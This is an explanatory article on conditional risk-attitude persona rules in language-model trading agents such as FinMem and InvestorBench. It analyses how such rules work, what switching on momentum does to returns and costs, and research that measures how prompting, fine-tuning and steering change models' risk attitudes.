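# Conditional persona instructions in language-model agents, and whether agents change their attitude to risk when told to

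## The instruction and how it works

A conditional persona instruction is a rule in a language-model agent's prompt that assigns the agent a role depending on the data it observes. In the best-known example, from stock trading, the agent should act as a risk-seeking investor when a stock's price has risen over the past few days, and as a risk-averse investor when it has fallen. A group at the Stevens Institute of Technology introduced the idea in 2023 for FinMem, a trading agent. The following year, several of the same researchers put a two-sentence version of the rule into InvestorBench, a benchmark for financial agents.

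A large language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt. An agent is such a model plus software that gives it new observations and carries out its decisions. *INVESTORBENCH* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) builds its agents from a core model and four modules. A perception module turns market data into text, a profile module describes the agent's role and task, a memory module stores news, company filings and earlier reflections, and an action module issues a buy, sell or hold order each day. The paper writes the daily decision as A ~ π(· | prompt), meaning that the model draws its action A from a probability distribution π, which changes with the wording of the prompt. Because the action is drawn at random, the same prompt can produce a buy on one run and a hold on the next, so a single run is weak evidence of whether an agent obeys an instruction.

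Developers usually put general instructions in the system prompt, which stays in place from one decision to the next. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), a live trading benchmark, the system prompt sets out the trading strategy and the meaning of each action. *EvolveTrade* (2026) treats the system prompt as the agent's written policy for gathering evidence, using tools, managing risk and dividing up a portfolio, and its system periodically rewrites that policy based on the agent's results. A conditional persona instruction, by contrast, stays fixed while the agent's role changes with the data.

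A persona, or role, is a character or attitude that a model is told to adopt, usually in the form "you are a...". It can be an occupation, a famous investor, or, as here, an attitude to risk.

Risk attitude is how far someone prefers a certain outcome to an uncertain one with the same average value. Take a choice between a certain $50 and a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, which is also worth $50 on average. A risk-averse person takes the $50 and might settle for $40 to avoid the toss. A risk-seeking person takes the toss and might turn down a certain $55 to keep it. A risk-neutral person has no preference. *Distributional Robust Portfolio Construction based on Investor Aversion* (2022) gives the textbook definition of risk aversion, a preference for the less uncertain outcome even when the uncertain one pays as much or more on average. Risk attitude varies in degree.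 Someone who would accept $40 is more averse than someone who would hold out for $48, and the label "risk-averse" does not specify how averse a person is.

People's attitudes to risk also change. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (2022), a paper on automated planning, separates static from dynamic attitudes and describes a model in which risk aversion falls after a pleasing result and grows after a disappointing one. One of its examples is a group of Italian investors who became markedly more averse to risky gambles after the 2008 financial crisis. The trading rule gives an agent a crude dynamic attitude that switches between two settings.

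### The printed rule and its origin

Li and colleagues print the full prompt in an appendix. It addresses the model as an experienced trading manager whose task is to make informed decisions on a given stock. In the setting they call self-adaptive, the prompt then gives a two-sentence rule. The first sentence is "When historical momentum is positive, you are a risk-seeking investor," and the second describes the agent as a risk-averse investor when that momentum is negative. A paragraph of background follows. For Tesla, it names the sectors the agent supposedly knows well (electric vehicles, energy storage) and summarizes the company's recent performance.

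InvestorBench took its agent design from FinMem, and a caption in the same appendix still describes the workflow as FinMem's. *FINMEM* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) built on Generative Agents, a framework by Joon Sung Park and colleagues for simulating everyday human behaviour. That framework already had a profile for the agent's character and a memory from which it retrieved relevant events. FinMem added, among other things, a mechanism for changing the agent's attitude to risk.

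FinMem's profile module contains professional background, which covers the sectors relevant to the stock and an overview of its past performance, and a choice of three risk settings. The risk-seeking setting steers the agent towards aggressive, high-reward trading, the risk-averse setting steers it towards a conservative approach, and the self-adaptive setting alternates between the two. Yu and colleagues describe this alternation as protection against prolonged losses in turbulent markets. The agent changes its attitude when cumulative return drops below zero within a short period, "such as three days", and changes back when the reverse happens. They also add a longer written explanation of each attitude. The InvestorBench version gives the model only the labels "risk-seeking" and "risk-averse", so the model has to infer what they mean.

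The profile text also affects the agent through memory retrieval. FinMem scores stored memories by adding up recency, importance and relevance, and retrieves the top few from each of three layers (five per layer in the main experiments, so fifteen in all). Relevance is the cosine similarity between vectors computed from the memory's text and the query's text, and the query includes the description of the agent's character. A role can therefore influence which news the model receives as well as how it interprets that news. With a fixed risk-averse profile, the query includes the words about caution every day. The two-sentence rule puts both roles in the query every day, so its contribution to the search presumably stays the same whichever role is in force.

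### Momentum, and one day of Tesla trading

Momentum in these prompts is the return of the stock over the last three trading days, which the software computes as a sum of logarithmic returns. If p₃ is today's closing price and p₀ the closing price three trading days ago, then

m = ln(p₁/p₀) + ln(p₂/p₁) + ln(p₃/p₂) = ln(p₃/p₀).

The prices in between cancel, so the sign of m depends only on whether the stock closed higher today than it did three trading days ago. A stock that fell on two of the three days can still have positive momentum.

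The worked example in the InvestorBench appendix uses Tesla stock on 25 October 2022, when it closed at $222.42 and the prompt gave its momentum as 7.05%. This implies a starting price of p₀ = 222.42 × e^(−0.0705), or about $207.28, and an ordinary percentage rise of 7.3%. Because momentum was positive, the rule assigned the risk-seeking role, and the agent bought. In its written explanation, the agent cited revenue growth, vehicle deliveries and cash flow, and added that positive momentum "encourages a risk-seeking strategy". The next day the price rose by $2.22, or 1%.

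*FINMEM* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the FinMem paper, compares all three profiles on the same day. The agent bought under the risk-seeking and self-adaptive profiles and held under the risk-averse one. The different result under the risk-averse profile is some evidence that the role description matters, though it comes from one day and one stock. The example cannot show whether the self-adaptive agent switches, because momentum was positive that day, and the self-adaptive and permanently risk-seeking agents are supposed to behave alike when it is. Testing for a switch would require the same comparison on a day when the stock had fallen.

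The agents' reasoning differed, however. Yu and colleagues report that the risk-seeking agent disregarded negative news while the self-adaptive agent weighed both good and bad news, which they attribute to the mention of risk aversion in the self-adaptive prompt. If they are right, the half of the rule that does not apply on a given day still affects the decision, and the self-adaptive agent differs somewhat from the risk-seeking one even in a rising market.

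The prompt also explains momentum as the idea that securities that have done well will continue to do well, and those that have done badly will continue to do badly. A model that acted only on this explanation, and not on the persona, would still lean towards buying Tesla on 25 October. Measuring what the persona adds would require a prompt that keeps the explanation but omits the rule.

### Three steps at which the rule can fail

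Following the rule takes three steps, and an agent can go wrong at any of them.

To read the condition, the model must work out from the data whether momentum is positive or negative. The software has already done the calculation, so the model needs only the sign of 7.05%, but that figure sits among other text about prices. One news item in the Tesla example reported that the shares were slightly down on the day and up 6% over the last five sessions, and a careless reader could mistake either statement for the condition. The template also uses the word "momentum" in two ways. In the test phase, it means the return over the previous three days. In the training phase, when the agent studies past data with the outcomes visible, it means the price change from the current day to the next, which was a rise of $2.22 in the Tesla example.

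The agent must then choose a role. If it has correctly read a momentum of −3%, it must pick the risk-averse role, which the rule assigns to a fall. It might fail to do so because it overlooks the two sentences of instruction in a long prompt full of company news, or because it follows a different view of falling prices, such as the idea that they are a good time to buy.

Then the agent has to act on the role. A model can write that it is now a risk-averse investor and still place the order it would have placed anyway. In explaining the Tesla purchase, the agent states the first two steps correctly, but the strong earnings figures alone could have led to the purchase. A written explanation is therefore weak evidence that the agent acted on the role. Changing only the role and seeing whether the orders change would provide better evidence.

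A developer can have ordinary code do the first two steps instead of the model. The code computes the sign of the momentum and inserts only the role that applies, so the model never receives the condition. Parts of the FinMem paper suggest a similar design, since they describe a stored catalogue of risk profiles that the system switches among. The InvestorBench wording leaves the switching to the model.

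Following the rule is also different from profiting by it. If Tesla had dropped $2.22 on 26 October, the purchase would have been just as faithful to the instruction but would have lost money. An agent that ignored the rule and bought every day would have made the same profit on that date. Yu and colleagues ask whether the three risk settings "truly differentiate" trading performance and answer by comparing returns, which were best under the self-adaptive setting for most of the stocks they tried. Returns depend on how well the agent followed the rule, how profitable the rule was in that market, and luck. Obedience should be measured separately, for example by the share of falling-momentum days on which the agent's orders were more cautious than those of an otherwise identical agent without the rule.

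### What the wording leaves open

Such a measure requires knowing what the rule demands, and here the two sources differ. InvestorBench ties the switch to the momentum of the stock. FinMem ties it to cumulative return, for which Yu and colleagues give this formula:

CR = Σ ln(pₜ₊₁/pₜ) · actionₜ

The first factor is the stock's return from one day to the next. The second is the agent's decision on day t, so cumulative return in this formula measures the agent's performance, which can differ from the stock's. The FinMem paper does not give the numbers for the three actions, but its formula makes sense with the coding in *When Agents Trade*, which uses 1 for buy, −1 for sell and 0 for hold.

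Now suppose the agent is short. A short seller borrows a share, sells it and must buy it back later, so they gain when the price falls and lose when it rises. The price rises from $100 to $102, $104 and $106 over three days, and the agent's action is −1 on each day. The stock's momentum is ln(106/100), or about +5.8%, so the agent's cumulative return is about −5.8%. This agent is a risk-seeking investor under InvestorBench's wording, but a risk-averse one under FinMem's wording when read with FinMem's own formula.

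| Action on all three days | Price | Stock's momentum | Agent's cumulative return | Role if momentum decides | Role if cumulative return decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | $100 to $106 | +5.8% | +5.8% | Risk-seeking | Risk-seeking |
| Sell | $100 to $106 | +5.8% | −5.8% | Risk-seeking | Risk-averse |
| Sell | $100 to $94 | −6.2% | +6.2% | Risk-averse | Risk-seeking |
| Hold | $100 to $94 | −6.2% | 0 | Risk-averse | Unclear |

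The two versions agree as long as the agent keeps betting on a rise, but they differ once it starts selling short. They also have different rationales. Becoming more cautious after one's own losses is close to the human pattern in the planning literature, and it fits the protective purpose that Yu and colleagues had in mind. If the attitude follows the stock instead, it changes in the same way even for an agent with no money at stake.

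The FinMem group may have meant the stock's return. Elsewhere in the paper, they use "cumulative return" for the past price movement from which the agent infers a trend, and the 2025 version attributes the Tesla purchase to positive historical momentum. Later readers have not settled the question. The survey *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026) classifies FinMem among methods that use past outcomes to revise later risk decisions, but then describes it as adjusting its risk stance "as market conditions change".

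The last row of the table shows a further gap. The InvestorBench rule covers positive and negative momentum but not zero. This hardly matters for a stock like Tesla, since the price would have to close within about a cent of its level three days earlier for the prompt to show 0.00%. Under FinMem's formula, however, zero is common. An agent that turns risk-averse after a loss and then holds for three days has a cumulative return of exactly zero over those days, however far the stock has fallen in the meantime. Because its return is no longer below zero, on a literal reading the agent may go back to seeking risk in the middle of a decline. In FinMem's training data, an unchanged price counts as a reason to buy, but that convention concerns the labels from which the agent learns and has no stated bearing on the role.

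The rule also does not specify how much to trade. FinMem chooses among buy, sell and hold for a single share, so a risk-seeking agent cannot express its attitude by buying ten shares where a cautious one would buy two. It is also not obvious which order is the cautious one. Yu and colleagues treat holding as the risk-averse choice, which is reasonable when hold is coded as 0, because the agent then earns and loses nothing. But *When Agents Trade* explains a hold as leaving the current position unchanged, and an investor who already owns the share would then remain fully exposed to changes in its price. That investor would have to sell the share for cash to get a certain outcome. A short seller reduces risk by buying to close the position, but a risk-seeking agent that expects a rising trend to continue would also buy, so opposite roles can lead to the same order.

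Other designers have tied style to numbers. In *TradingGroup* (2025), a system of several cooperating agents, one agent chooses the trading style. A risk-management module then sets the thresholds for taking a profit or cutting a loss by multiplying the stock's ten-day volatility by coefficients that depend on that style. The style also adjusts the size of each trade. An observer can check from the order record whether a change of style had its intended effect. The two sentences in InvestorBench don't allow this check, so an experimenter who wants to score the third step must first decide what a risk-averse order would look like for an agent in that position.

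## What switching with momentum does to risk and return

For simplicity, suppose the agent puts its whole portfolio into the stock in the risk-seeking role, and 20% into the stock and the rest into cash in the risk-averse role. Suppose too that it reads momentum correctly every day, always picks the right role and trades at the closing price. This agent obeys the rule perfectly even when it loses money, so its results give a baseline for judging real agents.

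### How often the role changes

As a first approximation, we can treat the stock's daily returns as independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. Three-day momentum is the sum of the last three returns. The next day, a new return replaces the oldest one, so the two days' sums share two of their three terms and have a correlation of 2/3. For a window of k days, the correlation is (k − 1)/k.

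The role flips when the two sums have opposite signs. Two normal variables with correlation ρ behave like the shadows of a randomly pointing arrow on two lines that meet at an angle θ, where cos θ = ρ. The shadows have opposite signs when the arrow lies in either of two wedges, each θ wide, out of a full circle of 2π. Therefore

P(flip) = 2θ/2π = arccos((k − 1)/k)/π.

For k = 3, the agent changes its role on 26.8% of trading days, or about 67 times in a year of 252 trading days, and keeps a role for less than four days on average. With a 20-day window, it changes its role on 10.1% of trading days.

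Each flip moves 80% of the portfolio, so the agent trades an average of 0.8 × 26.8% = 21.4% of its portfolio a day. If trading costs 0.1% of the value traded, the agent pays 252 × 21.4% × 0.1% = 5.4% of its portfolio over a year of 252 trading days.

### When switching pays

Write s for the sign of momentum, +1 or −1, and r for the next day's return. The agent's exposure to the stock is 0.6 + 0.4s, and its expected return before costs is

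0.6 · E[r] + 0.4 · E[s · r].

If past returns do not predict future ones, the agent's expected return before costs equals its average exposure times the stock's average return, and a constant position of the same average size would earn as much. Suppose a stock returns 8% a year on average with a yearly volatility of 20%. Its three-day momentum is positive on only 51.7% of days, because the upward drift over three days is small compared with the volatility. The agent's average exposure is then 61.4% and its expected return is 4.9%, which is less than the 5.4% it pays in costs, so it would lose money on average even though the stock tends to rise.

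It would also take more risk than necessary. An exposure that alternates between 100% and 20% gives about 72% of the stock's volatility, whereas a constant 60% gives 60% of it, for nearly the same expected return. (The comparison is kinder to the rule if price falls tend to precede turbulent days, since the agent then holds less stock when prices swing most.)

To beat the constant position, the agent needs momentum to predict the next day's return. Leaving the stock's average return aside, the gain from switching is 0.4 · E[s · r] a day and the cost is 0.8 times the flip rate times the cost per unit traded, so switching pays only if

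E[s · r] > 2 × cost × P(flip).

The position sizes cancel. A timid agent that moves between 60% and 40% faces the same condition as a bold one.

| Momentum window | Chance of a flip each day | Yearly cost at 0.1% | Average next-day return needed in the direction of momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 26.8% | 5.4% | 0.054% |
| 20 days | 10.1% | 2.0% | 0.020% |
| 60 days | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.012% |
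| 250 days | 2.8% | 0.6% | 0.006% |

Markets seem to offer much less than 0.054%. Safari and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Trends and Reversion in Financial Markets*, used 30 years of daily prices for 24 futures contracts on share indices, interest rates, currencies and commodities. They measured each trend's strength, φ, by its t-statistic, which compares the trend with noise, over ten horizons from two days to about four years. Apart from a constant risk premium, their best fit for the next day's return, in standard deviations, was 0.0129φ − 0.0062φ³, which peaks at about 0.7% of a standard deviation when φ is near 0.8. For the stock with 20% yearly volatility, the three-day rule needs 4.2% of a standard deviation, six times as much, and it would still need 1.4% for a stock three times as volatile.

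The cubic term is also a problem for a rule that uses only the sign of momentum. The fitted curve turns negative beyond a φ of about 1.4, so very strong rises tend to reverse, but the agent stays fully invested through them.

Three days is probably the wrong window as well. *Trends, Reversion, and Critical Phenomena in Financial Markets* (2020) reports that trends persist most clearly over horizons from a month to a year, and that the persistence seems to disappear at horizons shorter than a week. Safari and Schmidhuber also find that trend persistence has weakened over the decades, and estimate that it reaches zero between 2010 and 2030.

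Sepp and Lucic (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Trend-Following Systems*, reach a similar result for professional systems, which vary their positions with the strength of the trend and can also sell short. They prove that the expected profit of such a system, before trading costs, comes from autocorrelation (the correlation of returns with their own past) and drift. In a market with neither, the system is expected to lose the amount it spends on trading. Even with a correlation of 0.05 between one day's return and the next, their systems break even at a cost of 0.37% to 0.41% per unit of turnover, adjusted for volatility. They put realistic costs at 0.40% to 0.60%.

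Sepp and Lucic also tested three trend-following systems on up to 84 futures contracts from the end of 1999 to June 2026. After costs and fees, the systems had Sharpe ratios (average return over cash divided by volatility) of 0.47 to 0.55, about the same as an index of large trend-following funds. Two of the systems used windows of 250 and 20 days, and the third looked back over a hundred days. They chose these settings knowing the price history they were testing on. The evidence for momentum in general therefore gives little support to a three-day switch on one stock.

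The share of winning trades does not show whether a strategy is profitable on average either. *Trend followers lose more often than they gain* analyzes a coin-toss market in which a trader buys after a rise and sells at the first fall. The trader gains an average of 2 on a quarter of trades, loses 1 on half of them and breaks even on the rest, so the average profit is zero.

### A market where the noise can be turned up

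Navarro, Walter and Schweitzer (2008), in *Risk-Seeking versus Risk-Avoiding Investments in Noisy Periodic Environments*, simulated a rule very close to the persona rule. Their "risk-seeking" investor puts 100% of its budget into the market when it predicts a positive return and 10% when it does not. In one version the prediction is the average of the last few returns, which has the same sign as their sum, so this investor switches on momentum. Despite the label, its behaviour corresponds to the whole persona rule, including the cautious half. The "risk-avoiding" investor invests a share of its budget equal to the return it predicts, kept between 10% and 100%.

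Returns followed a sine wave with a period of 100 steps, to which the researchers added noise, ranging from none to pure noise. With little noise, the all-or-little strategy clearly did better. Its predictions were mostly right, and its errors came mainly when the wave was crossing zero, where returns were small and a mistake cost little. With a lot of noise, a wrong prediction could bring a large loss on the entire budget, and the proportional strategy did better.

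Navarro and colleagues nevertheless conclude that investing everything on a positive forecast is the best rule, which fits only the predictable half of their results. Real markets are much harder to predict. In Safari and Schmidhuber's data, the trend over any single horizon explains about 0.013% of the variance in the next day's return. The simulation also has no trading costs, and its investors cannot move the price. The finding that the best response to a forecast depends on its accuracy still applies to the trading agents, but the persona rule prescribes the same switch for a momentum of 0.1% as for one of 10%.

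### People and portfolio insurers

The rule makes an agent bolder after a rise and more cautious after a fall. The best-known theory of risky choice describes people who do the opposite. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) found that people tend to avoid risk when choosing among gains and seek it when choosing among losses, a pattern they called the reflection effect. The theory holds that people judge gains and losses from a reference point. Someone who has just lost money and still measures from the old level will accept a gamble that might bring them back to it. In an example from Ormos and Timotity's *Generalized asset pricing* (2015), an investor with typical parameters who is down 5% would accept a fair coin toss for up to about 12% either way, but would have refused any fair toss before the loss.

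Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson's *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990) supports the rule's direction for gains. In experiments with real money, people took more risk after winning, as if they were playing with the casino's money. After losing, they were especially drawn to bets that offered a chance to break even. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* follows individual horse-race bettors, who made riskier bets after gains and safer ones after losses, as the rule prescribes.

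One proposed reconciliation depends on whether the loss is final. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, found that people avoid risk after a realized loss, when the money has left the account, and take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper. Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated his main experiment with 203 participants, who could stake up to €2 on each of four rolls of a die at long odds. Those who had settled their losses before the last roll staked 16 cents less than those who had not. This difference was not statistically significant, and it was smaller than the 38 cents in the original. After gains, the difference was 22 cents and statistically significant. The effect disappeared at even or short odds, and most stocks are more like those bets than like long shots.

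So there is no single human pattern for the rule to copy. A model that buys more after a fall may be breaking the instruction but behaving as some people do, and one that becomes cautious might have done so without being told. The experiments all concern people's own wins and losses, so they are a closer comparison for FinMem, where the agent's own return sets the role, than for InvestorBench, where the stock's momentum does.

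Like the rule, portfolio insurance, a strategy institutions have used, cuts exposure to shares as their prices fall. Its purpose is to keep a portfolio above a chosen minimum. In one common version, the investor holds shares worth a fixed multiple of the amount by which the portfolio exceeds that minimum. With a portfolio of $100, a minimum of $80 and a multiple of 3, the investor holds $60 in shares. If shares fall by 10%, the portfolio is worth $94 and the target becomes 3 × $14 = $42, so the investor sells $12 of the remaining $54. The investor keeps selling if shares keep falling. The persona rule has no minimum, and the agent's losses stop affecting it after three days.

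### The rule as protection

The best argument for switching is still that it protects against losses. Suppose a stock loses 0.5% a day on average for sixty days, with a daily standard deviation of 2%. Its daily returns add up to a loss of 30%. Three-day momentum is negative on about two-thirds of those days, so the agent loses about 14%, plus 1% in costs, while a constant 60% position loses 18%. FinMem's switching rule is meant for prolonged declines like this one. It helps here, although a constant 20% position would have lost only 6%.

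Sudden reversals have the opposite effect. If a stock rises for three days, drops 10% in one day and recovers completely the next, the agent bears the full loss but gets only a fifth of the recovery. It ends about 8% below where it was before the drop.

Losses can also be a sign that the model is wrong, which is a second reason for caution that the calculations with normal distributions leave out. *WARNING* (2010), an essay on the limits of mathematical models in finance, describes a hedge-fund strategy that lost about 25% in three days in August 2007. Based on the previous year's volatility, a loss that large should happen about once in 6.4 billion years. It is more sensible to conclude that the model was wrong, and the essay argues that a manager whose model may be missing something has reason to make smaller bets after a certain level of losses. A language-model agent has at least as much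 reason to distrust its own forecasts. This argument supports reducing risk after the agent's own losses, as FinMem's formula does, but it gives no reason to return to full risk after three good days.

### Many agents with one rule

The calculations so far treat the agent as too small to affect prices. Now suppose that a thousand agents with $1 million each follow the same rule on the same stock. They all receive the same closing prices, so the momentum they calculate changes sign on the same day. If it turns negative, they all try to sell at once, for a total of $800 million of stock. If they had reached their views independently, some would be buying while others sold, and their orders would partly cancel out.

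The agents' orders can then feed back into the condition. Heavy selling lowers the closing price, which enters the next day's momentum figure. This helps keep those agents in the risk-averse role and may push agents with slightly longer windows into it. Buying reinforces a rise in the same way. Investors using portfolio insurance ran into this problem in October 1987, when US share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day. The presidential commission that investigated the crash blamed much of it on portfolio insurers who sold mechanically, whatever the price.

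Random variation in the models' output and differences in their prompts would scatter some of the orders. FinMem's wording could scatter them further, because agents with different trading histories have different cumulative returns. But agents that have simply held the stock would still switch together.

Crowding could also remove any profit from momentum in the longer run. Safari and Schmidhuber attribute the persistence of trends to herding among investors, and the decline in that persistence to the amount of money that has gone into following trends. The first agents to adopt a momentum rule might gain when later ones push prices further in the same direction. The last to adopt it buy after most of the rise and are fully invested when prices reverse.

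## Questionnaires, lotteries and auctions with an assigned risk attitude

The agent in those calculations always acted on its role. To test whether a real model does, researchers can leave out the momentum rule and give the model one fixed attitude, for example by telling it that it is a risk-averse investor. They ask it to choose, then repeat the question with a different attitude or with none. The model doesn't have to read a condition or pick a role, so the experiment tests only the last of the three steps, acting on the role.

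The result depends on the model's attitude to risk before it is given an instruction. A model that is already cautious may not change when told to be cautious, which will then look like a failure to follow the instruction.

### Attitudes before any instruction

Economists often describe a risk attitude with a utility function, which turns an amount of money x into a number U(x) for how much a person values it. The person then picks the option with the highest average utility. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, used a function with constant relative risk aversion:

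U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

The number r is positive for a risk-averse person, zero for a risk-neutral one and negative for a risk-seeking one. At r = 1, the logarithm of x replaces the formula. "Constant relative" means that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the person's choice.

In a survey in Sydney, people chose between a gamble that paid 20 or 0.5 with equal probability, worth 10.25 on average, and a guaranteed 8, 6 or 4. The respondents' average r was 0.42. For a person with that r, the two payoffs have utilities of 9.80 and 1.15, so the gamble has an average utility of 5.48, the same as a guaranteed 7.33. This person takes the guaranteed 8 but gambles when the alternative is 6 or 4.

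Song and colleagues then had two OpenAI models from 2024 play the same respondents. GPT-4o's choices gave an r of 1.387. An agent with that r values the gamble at only 1.72 and refuses it in all three cases. The choices of o1-mini gave an r of 0.641, at which an agent values the gamble at 5.60 and takes it over a certain 4 but not over a certain 6.

| City | Respondents | r of the people | r of GPT-4o | r of o1-mini |
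|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

The models were more risk-averse than the people they imitated, except for o1-mini in Hong Kong. Each prompt gave the model a respondent's age, gender, city, education and income, and told it to weigh expected income against potential risks, so these are not quite default attitudes. For the Nanjing respondents, GPT-4o became more risk-averse when the researchers translated the prompt into Chinese (r rose from 0.357 to 0.951), although the translation added no instruction to be more cautious.

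An agent may choose cautiously because it sees a lot of danger, or because it is unwilling to accept even a little. Lotteries with stated odds mostly remove the first cause, but a trading agent has to judge the danger for itself. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, separated the two causes in 100 people and six models from 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2. Each person and model steered a simulated drone through wind, assigned patients a level of urgency, and divided a portfolio among assets of low, medium and high volatility.

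In every trial the participant rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted its actions into five classes, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). They fitted a curve that gives the expected class of action at each level of perceived danger, and used the curve's average height as their measure of risk attitude. If two agents report the same danger, the one with the higher curve takes more risk.

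Five of the six models kept the same order in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The models also covered a much narrower range of attitudes than the people did. The consistent order is modest evidence for a stable trait, since there were only six models and the agreement is perfect only without Grok 4. The models also rated the danger themselves, and in the drone task they did so after the flight, when their earlier actions could have influenced the rating.

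Sun and colleagues assigned no personas, but the same ambiguity arises when researchers do assign them. An instruction to be risk-averse could make a model forecast more risk from the same news, or act more cautiously on the same forecast. Its orders might be the same either way, but in the first case the instruction would also have distorted its forecasts.

### Answers to questionnaires

Financial advisers use questionnaires to measure clients' risk tolerance. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave one such questionnaire, the 13-item Grable-Lytton scale, to six small open models from 2024 and early 2025. Scores run from 13 to 47, and higher scores mean more tolerance for risk. The researchers wrote prompts in neutral, aggressive and cautious tones, with five wordings of each, and averaged the scores over 20 sets of answers.

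| Model | Neutral | Aggressive | Cautious | Aggressive minus cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 9.9 |

All six models moved in the right direction under both tones. The two with "Instruct" in their names moved the most. They have had instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. For Llama, tuning almost tripled the gap between the aggressive and cautious scores. A trading agent would normally run on a tuned model, so the larger shifts are the relevant ones.

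Those shifts are large enough to look like caricature. The tuned Qwen model's scores covered 84% of the scale, so it gave close to the most extreme answer on question after question. Probably few investors who call themselves cautious would answer that way.

A high score on the scale can also reflect a comparison of average payoffs rather than a taste for risk. In one question, a game-show contestant can take $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option scores highest for risk tolerance, but it is also worth the most on average, at $5,000, so a risk-neutral contestant would choose it too.

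In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave three larger models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B) a seven-question form from the broker Charles Schwab. Five questions measure risk tolerance and two measure the investor's time horizon. To assign a risk attitude, the researchers changed only the first sentence of the prompt, for example to "Suppose you are a risk-averse individual". They collected 100 sets of answers from each model for each attitude.

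| Assigned attitude | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.7 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |

The risk scores again came out in the right order in every model, partly because the models were repeating their instructions. One question asks how willing the investor is to take risks, from below average to above average, and a model that has just read "risk-averse" can answer it without weighing any risk. Each set of answers also began in a new conversation, so the scores don't measure whether the attitude would last through months of trading.

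Other descriptions moved the scores just as far. An investor with "no investing experience" scored 9.6, 9.0 and 5.2 in the three models, lower than the risk-averse investor in each. Two of the questions are about knowledge and past investments, so a novice has to score low on them. Professional experience raised the scores above their defaults. These results suggest that two of the descriptions in the InvestorBench prompt, "experienced trading manager" and "risk-averse investor", move scores in opposite directions.

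The label also had opposite effects on the investor's time horizon in different models. GPT-4o gave the risk-seeking investor a longer time horizon than the risk-averse one, and Gemini gave the risk-seeking investor a much shorter one.

### Training instead of instructing

A developer can also change a model's risk attitude by training it. Wang and colleagues chose six target utility functions, including constant relative risk aversion with r set to 1, 0.71 and −5. They used each function to generate choices between pairs of lotteries, then tried to get the models to choose the same way on new pairs.

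They first put up to 40 of the generated choices into the prompt as examples, but adding more did not improve accuracy. Then they trained the models with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to output the target choice, and with direct preference optimization, which teaches it to rate the target choice above the alternative. Direct preference optimization worked better overall, with accuracies between 85% and 98%. Because the generated choices contained some randomness, the target functions would have scored only between 94% and almost 100%.

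Wang and colleagues conclude that prompting of this kind is ineffective. Their prompts contained examples of choices, and the same models had responded to plain instructions on the questionnaire, so the conclusion does not cover all prompting. The examples failed to convey an exact degree of risk aversion. A developer who needs a particular degree may have to train the model for it.

The trained attitude carried over only partly to other tasks. With four lotteries to choose from instead of two, accuracy fell to between 71% and 94%. On a questionnaire, the trained models differed mostly in financial risk-taking and much less in health, ethics, recreation and social life, a pattern that would suit a trading agent. Switching attitudes is a harder problem, because an agent with two trained attitudes would need to swap one set of weights for the other whenever momentum changed sign, or about 67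 times a year on the earlier estimate.

A third method, steering, adds a vector to the model's internal activity while it runs. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared steering with system prompts on four models, using the same text to build the vector and write the prompt. Behaviour moved against the intended direction only under steering, which counts in favour of plain instructions.

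### Reserve prices

Answers to a questionnaire have no consequences, but Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, gave models a task with profits, selling an item in a second-price auction. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The seller sets a reserve price before the bidding, and the item stays unsold if no bid reaches it. If only one bid does, the winner pays the reserve price. A high reserve price is a gamble because it can make a single keen buyer pay more but can also leave the seller with nothing.

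GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models from 2024 and early 2025, each played 40 auction sellers. Each seller played 60 rounds with one to ten buyers and learned its profit after each round, so its choices were less isolated from one another than questionnaire answers. Telling sellers to seek risk raised their reserve prices. Sellers told to avoid risk set prices close to those of sellers given no instruction.

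Feng and colleagues infer that the models are conservative by default. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average reserve price without instructions was 16 for GPT-4o, 18 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 27 for people. The caution is clearest with only one buyer, where GPT-4o's average price was about 2. Under one of the experiment's two distributions of buyers' valuations, a price of 2 sells the item 73% of the time and earns 1.5 on average, while a price of 42 sells it a quarter of the time and earns 10.5, the most any price can earn.

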